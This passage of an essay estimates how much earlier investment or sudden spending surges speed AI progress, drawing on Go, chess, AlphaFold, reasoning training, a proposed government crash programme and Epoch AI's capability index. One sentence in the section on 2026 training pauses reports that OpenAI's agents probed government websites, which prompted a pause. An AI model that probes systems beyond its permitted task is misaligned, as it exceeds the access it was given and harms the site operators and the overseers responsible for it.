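The Japanese government came closer to testing whether earlier investment would bring results sooner. From 1982 to 1992, its Fifth Generation Computer project tried to build computers that reason by logical inference. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that it received ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and employed about 100 young engineers. The project built five models of a parallel computer, including one that had 512 processors according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

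One of the programs written to test these machines played Go. Its name was GOG, and its makers wanted it to match an average human player. Nitta and Wong, in *The Role of Massive Parallelism in Parallel Inference Applications* (1993), explain that it chose a move in three stages:

1. It sorted the stones on the board into connected strings, then into groups of nearby strings, and estimated how strong each group was.
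2. Twelve kinds of hand-written knowledge proposed moves and gave each a value. One knew standard corner openings, for example, and another looked for captures.
3. The program added up the values proposed for each point and played on the point with the highest total.

GOG chose its moves five to seven and a half times faster on 16 processors than on one, but the extra speed did not make it a strong player. A single-processor version won two games and lost three in a tournament against other programs, and Nitta and Wong rated it "considerably weaker than an average player". In the 1992 Ing contest GOG came fourth, behind three programs that Smart Games credits to one programmer each.

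Nitta and Wong did not expect larger machines to solve the problem. They estimated that searching seven moves ahead would take ten million times as much work in Go as in chess. Their own figures of about 150 possible moves a turn in Go and 30 in chess give a factor of only 5^7, or about 78,000. Even so, if hardware speed doubled every 2.5 years, it would take about 40 years to increase by that factor. They suggested that programmers might instead need better languages for describing how people think about the board. This was a reasonable guess, but the methods that later worked used random games and learned networks. The project had deliberately chosen logic programming over neural networks.

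GOG was one of seven test applications and probably received a small part of the budget, so it is weak evidence about how much money could have achieved. It is better evidence of how money is spent when nobody knows the right method. The engineers built what the project's founders believed in, and a well-funded Go team in 1990 would probably have done something similar.

### Chess, where effort was steadier

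Chess already had a main method that worked, and researchers advanced it through steady work and a large company's support. Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell began building chess machines as students at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. IBM hired them in 1989, and they developed Deep Blue there with a small group of colleagues. The 1997 machine combined 30 ordinary processors with 480 chips made only for chess.

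Those chips brought the victory over Kasparov forward by years. AI Impacts gives 2006 as the date of the first program rated above any human. If ordinary computers caught up only then, IBM's hardware brought the win forward by up to nine years. The true figure is probably lower, because winning one match is easier than holding a higher rating. IBM's spending on hardware helped because chess programs play better when they search faster, which was hardly true of Go programs before 2006.

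Better software could have done as much as the special chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes a 2019 experiment in which Stockfish 8, a chess program released in 2016, played 10,000 matches against older programs and slowed-down copies of itself. The experiment limited the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine, matching each limit to the speed of computers from a particular year. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue won with a supercomputer.

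Its largest advantage over the best programs of any period was equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage shrank on still older computers, because no program can do much on a very slow machine. The years are approximate because the test allowed more memory than a 486 could hold, and the dates matched to each speed could be off by up to two years. A follow-up by the same author, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, changed the details of the curve but again found a maximum of about ten years.

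Earlier investment in chess software would have brought the results forward by less than ten years. Stockfish's programmers in 2016 knew things that nobody knew in 1994, and they had much faster computers on which to test each idea. A larger team in the 1980s would have discovered some of their improvements and missed others.

Hindsight would have helped more in Go. KataGo used about a fiftieth of the computing that Facebook had used for ELF OpenGo, a saving equal to about 14 years of hardware progress. In 2009, a university group with KataGo's code could have trained a program strong enough to beat professionals for less than $300,000, if it could have made the code run well on the chips of the time. The main thing the field lacked then was knowledge of how to train such a program.

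### How much sooner for Go

The lower estimate for Go is two years. It assumes that a Go team could not have brought forward the advance in image recognition of late 2012, but would have used it at once. DeepMind played Lee Sedol about 15 months after publishing its first move-predicting network. A team that was ready at the end of 2012 could therefore have played that match in spring 2014, when the hardware would have cost less than twice as much. The estimate is the same whether the team started in 2004 or 2009.

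This could be too generous. AlphaGo also depended on deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the results of its own actions, and DeepMind published its first major work on that, using Atari games, only in 2013. A team in 2013 would have had to develop both techniques at once. Several members of AlphaGo's team also knew computer Go well by 2014, and they gained some of that experience in the years that an earlier start would have skipped.

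The upper estimate is five years, which would have put the match in early 2011. It assumes that the team would have discovered for itself that deep networks can judge Go positions. Unlike image researchers, the team would not have needed people to label examples by hand, because game records already show which move a strong player chose and who won. The computing would have cost four times as much as in 2016, but a company of Google's size could have paid for it.

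The Fifth Generation project is the main reason to doubt this. In 2009 the newest successful idea was tree search with random games, and a well-funded team would probably have spent most of its money on running more of those games. MoGo had gained little visible strength from doing so on a supercomputer. Starting in 2004 instead would probably not have added much, since the team would have spent its first years without tree search or easily programmable graphics chips. Either start could plausibly have brought the results two to five years sooner, with the lower half of that range more likely.

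### How much sooner for proteins

AlphaFold depended more heavily on data that others collected.

| Ingredient | Available by | Could a team of DeepMind's size have had it sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough related sequences for many proteins | around 2010, and still growing in 2020 | no |
| Tens of thousands of measured structures | the late 2000s | no |
| Co-evolution methods that worked on real proteins | about 2011 | perhaps slightly |
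| Deep residual networks | end of 2015 | probably not |
| Attention as the main part of a network | 2017 | perhaps |

A team in 2008 would have had well under half as many protein structures to train on as DeepMind had. If the public archive's yearly intake rose steadily from about 2,800 structures in 2001 to 10,800 in 2016, the archive gained about 31,000 structures from 2001 to 2007 and 90,000 in the next ten years. OpenFold, the academic rebuild of AlphaFold 2, trained on 132,000 protein chains, according to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. The salaries of DeepMind's team, an estimated $14.4 million, would have paid for only 64 to 111 structures at the Protein Structure Initiative's cost of $130,000 to $225,000 each.

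The number of known protein sequences was probably the tighter limit. Even the co-evolution methods that worked, from about 2011, took years to show results. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi recalls that they barely improved scores on the hardest targets in 2014, because most of those proteins had too few known relatives. Their power became clear only in 2016. Good alignments still matter, and the review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* advises biologists who want a single structure to use AlphaFold 2 and put more effort into the alignment.

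Computing power was less of an obstacle, though the lack of it would have slowed the work. With the same number of chips in 2010, each a sixteenth as fast, a full AlphaFold 2 training run would have taken 176 days, as long as on a single TPU board in 2020. Adding chips would have helped less and less. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2024) found in *ScaleFold* that this happened in AlphaFold's training largely because the chips spent too much time exchanging data. After fixing this, they completed the first stage of training in 10 hours on 2,080 modern GPUs, compared with the original seven days.

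Short tests would have made up for much of the delay. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) reports that OpenFold reaches as much as 90 percent of its final accuracy in less than 3 percent of its training time. That is about eight hours of an 11-day run, or just over five days on the slower chips, so a team could have tried well over 100 designs one after another in two years. But OpenFold is a design that already works, and nobody knows how clearly a short test would have separated good ideas from bad ones earlier in the search.

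It seems plausible that earlier investment would have brought accuracy like AlphaFold 2's one to four years sooner. The lower figure is based on attention being the last missing ingredient. Attention became popular in 2017, and DeepMind needed two years to design and train its new system. This puts the result in 2019, although CASP would not have confirmed it until 2020. The case for a larger gain is that DeepMind first had to find out that its 2018 system could not improve much further. A team that reached the same plateau in 2015 or 2016 would have started looking for a new design sooner.

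A gain of four years, the upper figure, would put the result in 2016. The team would have had to invent something like attention a year before language researchers made it popular, and train on smaller collections of sequences. Having fewer sequences might not have ruined the result by itself, since AlphaFold 2 lost only 6.1 points without two of its large databases. But it seems much less likely that the team would have invented the design that early, so a gain of one or two years is more likely than four.

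Starting in 2010 instead of 2015 would probably have changed these figures little, and the same people with the same budget might well have spent the first five years building a better simulator. The Fifth Generation project had written a protein folding simulator by 1992, and the Blue Gene and Anton projects also spent their money on simulation. John Jumper, who later led AlphaFold 2, was working on Anton's simulations in 2010.

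## Sudden spending increases in AI that is already well funded

When DeepMind began working on Go, its rivals were teams of one or two people, and most had no more than a few dozen processors. No newcomer could outspend the companies that build *large language models*, the programs behind chatbots, by such a margin, because their budgets are already enormous. Spending could still rise suddenly, either across the whole industry or in a part of it that has so far received little money. How far this would push results ahead of trend can partly be calculated.

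### What a surge is worth in years

The value of a spending surge depends on how fast compute was growing before it. If compute normally multiplies by g every year, a one-off increase by a factor of k brings forward

ln k / ln g

years of growth.

| Normal growth in compute | Twofold surge | Tenfold surge | Hundredfold surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
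| 4 times a year | 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.3 times a year | 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 16.6 years |

The top two rows describe the largest AI training runs, for which Epoch AI uses a growth rate of about four times a year. The bottom row describes a field with a flat budget, where compute grows only because chip speed per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. A tenfold surge in that field equals about eight years of normal growth. At the frontier of AI it equals less than two, because companies would soon have made the same increase anyway. This difference alone explains much of why a lead like the one in Go would be hard to repeat at the frontier.

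The lead also lasts only if growth continues at its normal rate after the surge. If a company has just bought next year's chips early, its lead disappears once the usual trend reaches the same level.

Algorithms also improve while compute grows, which shortens the lead further. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky guessed that twice as much hardware might bring results about three months earlier, so a tenfold surge would give a lead of about ten months. Christiano guessed that doubling the compute was equivalent to about a year of better software. Fivefold annual growth in compute is 2.3 doublings, and software adds the equivalent of one more, so a tenfold surge (3.3 doublings) would give a lead of about one year. Both guesses were offhand, but they imply similar leads even though Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about much else.

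Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed a real surge, between OpenAI's announcement of the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and that of its much more capable successor, GPT-3, in May 2020. Yudkowsky wrote that a whole range of abilities seemed to click into place at once. Christiano agreed that it was a lot of progress, but pointed out that "spending 100x more is a lot more money". At fivefold growth per year, a hundredfold increase would take 2.9 years. It took 15 months, so GPT-3 would have been about 1.6 years ahead of trend. On Christiano's reading, much of the apparent leap came from fitting several years of spending growth into little more than one, which OpenAI could do because GPT-2 had been cheap.

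### The ceiling on spending

That is no longer true of the industry as a whole. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to spend 77 percent more on data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment than in 2025. Ten times that $725 billion would be $7.25 trillion, or 24 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), based on the GDP of about $30.5 trillion implied by figures in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). A hundredfold increase would be more than twice US GDP. The comparison is rough because the companies spend some of this money abroad and some on things other than AI.

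A surge by one company would also quickly hit this ceiling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. To spend ten times its own trend within a year, Anthropic would have to multiply its spending by 40, to about $1.6 trillion. That is more than double what the other four companies together planned for 2026.

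A tenfold increase in spending might also buy much less than ten times the compute. Christiano expected in 2021 that investment would grow until the supply of skilled workers limited it, and that companies would bid up the prices of chips and other inputs.

He did say he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research and development spending jumped from $100 billion over the industry's entire history to $1 trillion in a single year. The planned rise in capital spending for 2026 was 1.8-fold, well short of that jump, although capital spending isn't the same as research spending.

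A company can also create a surge without spending more by giving one training run a larger share of its chips. If the largest run normally gets 10 percent of the company's compute, raising its share to 50 percent makes it five times as large, which equals one year of growth. The maximum is a tenfold increase, or 1.4 years of growth, and it would leave no chips for customers or for testing the company's next ideas.

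The usual growth of the largest training runs may already be using up this reserve. Epoch AI found that total AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, then unless they also get longer, their share of that capacity has to rise by about half each year, which can't continue for long.

### A cheap stage in an expensive industry

Yudkowsky objected to this kind of arithmetic because total spending can hide the surge that matters. A technology can belong to an industry that spends trillions and still be on its "weird outskirt", where somebody invests a billion dollars before anyone else has invested a hundred million.

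Something like this happened in 2024. Companies build a language model mainly by *pre-training* it to predict text from a huge collection. In a later stage, *reasoning training*, the model attempts difficult problems, often in mathematics or programming, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use the approaches that lead to correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known models trained this way, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

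The new stage was very cheap at first. Epoch AI puts the cost of reinforcement learning for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about $1 million, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pre-training. It estimates that this stage took 6 × 10^23 operations, about a fifth of the computing for R1's pre-training. The share was below 1 percent for a reasoning model from Nvidia and below 0.01 percent for one from Microsoft, but both companies also trained their models on solutions written by other reasoning models, which saved them much of the work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains".

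A stage this small can grow very fast without adding much to total compute. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reasoning training.

| Reasoning training | Total compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9 percent |
| 100 | 200 | 82 percent |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450 percent |

The first tenfold increase in reasoning training adds very little to total spending, and the second nearly doubles it. The third multiplies total spending by 5.5, which is more than a normal year's growth. After that, spending on reasoning training can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

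OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for reasoning training in o3 as in o1, which it had released four months earlier. In May 2025 Epoch AI predicted that at this pace reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, and that progress might then slow. It also warned that laboratories could run out of suitable problems, and that the gains might not carry over from mathematics and programming to tasks where answers are harder to check. Ord is more pessimistic in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, calculating that a laboratory typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. At fivefold growth a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years.

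Lack of money doesn't explain why reasoning training arrived when it did. Epoch AI attributes o1's improvement over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to a major algorithmic innovation rather than to much more training compute, so this first step fits the readiness explanation. The scale-up from o1 to o3 fits the neglect explanation better, because a working method existed and nobody had yet spent much on it. But OpenAI, which scaled it up, was already one of the richest companies in the field, and its lead was short. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, while Go programmers had needed much longer to catch up with AlphaGo.

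### A government crash programme

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project for AI its top recommendation. The aim would be to build artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Berg and Ho estimated what such a programme could achieve if the government pooled the country's private AI compute and spent about the same share of GDP as the biggest past programmes. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, a share that would be $122 billion in 2025. NASA's budget peaked at 0.8 percent during the Apollo programme, which would be $244 billion.

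Berg and Ho assume three years of spending at the Apollo level, with 80 percent of the money going to chips and each dollar buying 30 percent more computing power every year. If all the chips worked on a single training run for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. A second estimate, based on Nvidia's sales, gives 3 × 10^29. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest training run known when they wrote.

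They did not expect a shortage of electricity to prevent this. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power stations in 2027. The government could also use emergency powers to give the project priority for equipment.

Even this programme would be only about two years ahead of schedule by their estimate. A rough check gives slightly less. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year from Grok 3's size in February 2025, they would reach about 2 × 10^28 operations by the end of 2027. The crash programme's run would be almost ten times as large, which is equivalent to 1.6 more years of growth at that rate. An earlier study by Epoch AI had concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030 without such a programme.

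Pooling alone would account for about one year of the lead, because the largest project would have four to five times as much compute. New money matters less than it did when Berg and Ho wrote, because spending is already so high. Four companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, which is 2.4 percent of GDP and three times NASA's share at the height of Apollo. Another $244 billion would increase that spending by a third, which would add about two months to the lead if compute grows fivefold a year.

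The estimate could also be too high for practical reasons. A war over Taiwan might prompt the programme, but it would also cut off the main supply of advanced chips. Laboratories normally test a much larger training run in stages, and more money doesn't shorten every stage. Berg and Ho suggest this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than planned.

### The original Manhattan Project

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the original Manhattan Project in 2021. Christiano saw nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what was plausible for AI, where someone could spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage. He thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that was outspending almost everyone on weapons. He stressed that the first bombs took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that they became a much better use of military money only after several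 more years of work.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano would explain away the atomic bomb as well. He said the bomb arguably didn't change the outcome of the war, and that one could surely graph destruction per dollar of total military spending in a way that made nuclear weapons look like business as usual. He suspected such a graph would reassure people without helping them predict what was coming.

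Christiano then corrected his own numbers in a way that helps Yudkowsky's argument. He put the United States at only about 35 percent of world spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project at a couple of percent of the American total, so the project was less than 1 percent of world munitions spending. If these figures are right, the case is very close to Yudkowsky's outskirt, because one country could use a small part of its budget to develop a weapon that nobody had built, even though munitions were already one of the best-funded activities in history.

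The comparison with AI is weaker now that $100 billion is an ordinary budget. The four companies planned to spend an average of $181 billion each in 2026. With several rivals spending that much, it is harder for any one of them to get as far ahead as the United States was in 1945, although a secret discovery could still put one in the lead.

### What happened to the pace of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to check whether spending has caused jumps. It combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, on a scale that puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the best score rose by less than 4 points in the 15 months after GPT-4 appeared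 in March 2023. The index may therefore exaggerate the change by comparing the later period with an unusually slow one.

Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. It also found that progress on a separate measure, the length of tasks AI can complete, sped up by 40 percent starting in October 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress. Progress had sped up on three of them, and the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

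o1 raised the record score from 130.0 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December. At the old rate of 8 points a year, that 12.7-point gain would have taken 1.6 years instead of six months, so o1 was about 1.1 years ahead of trend. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning training, it was 1.6 years ahead. By June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5, the lead over the trend had grown to between 2.1 and 3.4 years. Reasoning training thus produced a break in the trend, but a much smaller one than in Go. About half of the lead came with o1, and the rest built up gradually afterwards.

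Total spending doesn't explain the break well. If each doubling of spending adds the same number of points, a laboratory whose budget grows fourfold a year would need sixteenfold growth to double its pace of improvement. Anthropic's and OpenAI's average growth doesn't suggest a change that large, though averages can hide one. Reasoning training did grow fast enough, increasing tenfold in four months, which would be a thousandfold in a year if it continued.

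The large budgets of 2025 and 2026 produced no second break in the trend. The record rose by 12.4 points between December 2024 and December 2025, then by another 7.4 points in the six months to June 2026, a rate of 15 a year. The margin of error on a single score is about three points, so the two rates are hard to tell apart. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, which continues at much the same pace. These scores show no sign of the slowdown that Epoch AI had thought possible once reasoning training caught up. Either reasoning training still had room to grow or other improvements took over.

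Pauses in training make the second half of 2026 harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. These pauses affected the stage of training that had been driving progress, while the companies kept paying for chips. A slower rise in the index over the following months therefore wouldn't show that spending had stopped producing progress, and a burst of progress after training resumed could look like a jump. Epoch AI also changed the index's statistical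 method in November, so scores from before and after that month may not be directly comparable.

### xAI and Meta

xAI and Meta come close to being tests of what a rich newcomer can do in a crowded field. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, several years after OpenAI and DeepMind began working on language models. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus, in just over four months, when even 16 months would usually be considered very fast. Meta is a less clear case because it had done AI research for years (as Facebook, it built the Go program darkforest) and was publishing language models by early 2023.

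Neither company set a record on the index between March 2023 and the beginning of August 2026. The table compares some of their main models with the best score at the time, using Epoch AI's dates and scores.

| Model | Company | Date | Score | Record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 128.97 | 130.00 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 133.03 | 144.63 | 11.6 |
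| Grok 3 | xAI | April 2025 | 139.07 | 144.63 | 5.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 146.91 | 147.51 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | February 2026 | 152.09 | 156.22 | 4.1 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 152.56 | 158.55 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | July 2026 | 153.90 | 162.48 | 8.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | July 2026 | 154.33 | 162.48 | 8.2 |

Grok 4 came so close to the best model that the two may have been level for a few weeks, until GPT-5 appeared. xAI reached that point within about two years, which is impressive and shows that money can buy quick entry into the leading group. It did not put xAI ahead of the others, and a year later the company was about seven months behind at the current rate of progress. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index.

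Grok 3 is the most direct test of the effect of compute alone. Epoch AI lists it as the first model trained with more than an estimated 10^26 operations, making it the largest known training run at the time. When xAI released it in February 2025, it scored 3.6 points below the record holder, o1, whose lead came from a new training stage.

This is roughly what Christiano would expect from a heavily funded latecomer in a field where others have already made the easy improvements. But a shortage of the right people or a poor choice of methods would also explain it, and two companies are a small sample. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.33 in July 2026, about three points above the best score that either xAI or Meta had reached. Chinese developers probably have far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of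 Colossus 2, which succeeded xAI's first data centre and is the largest AI data centre in the world.
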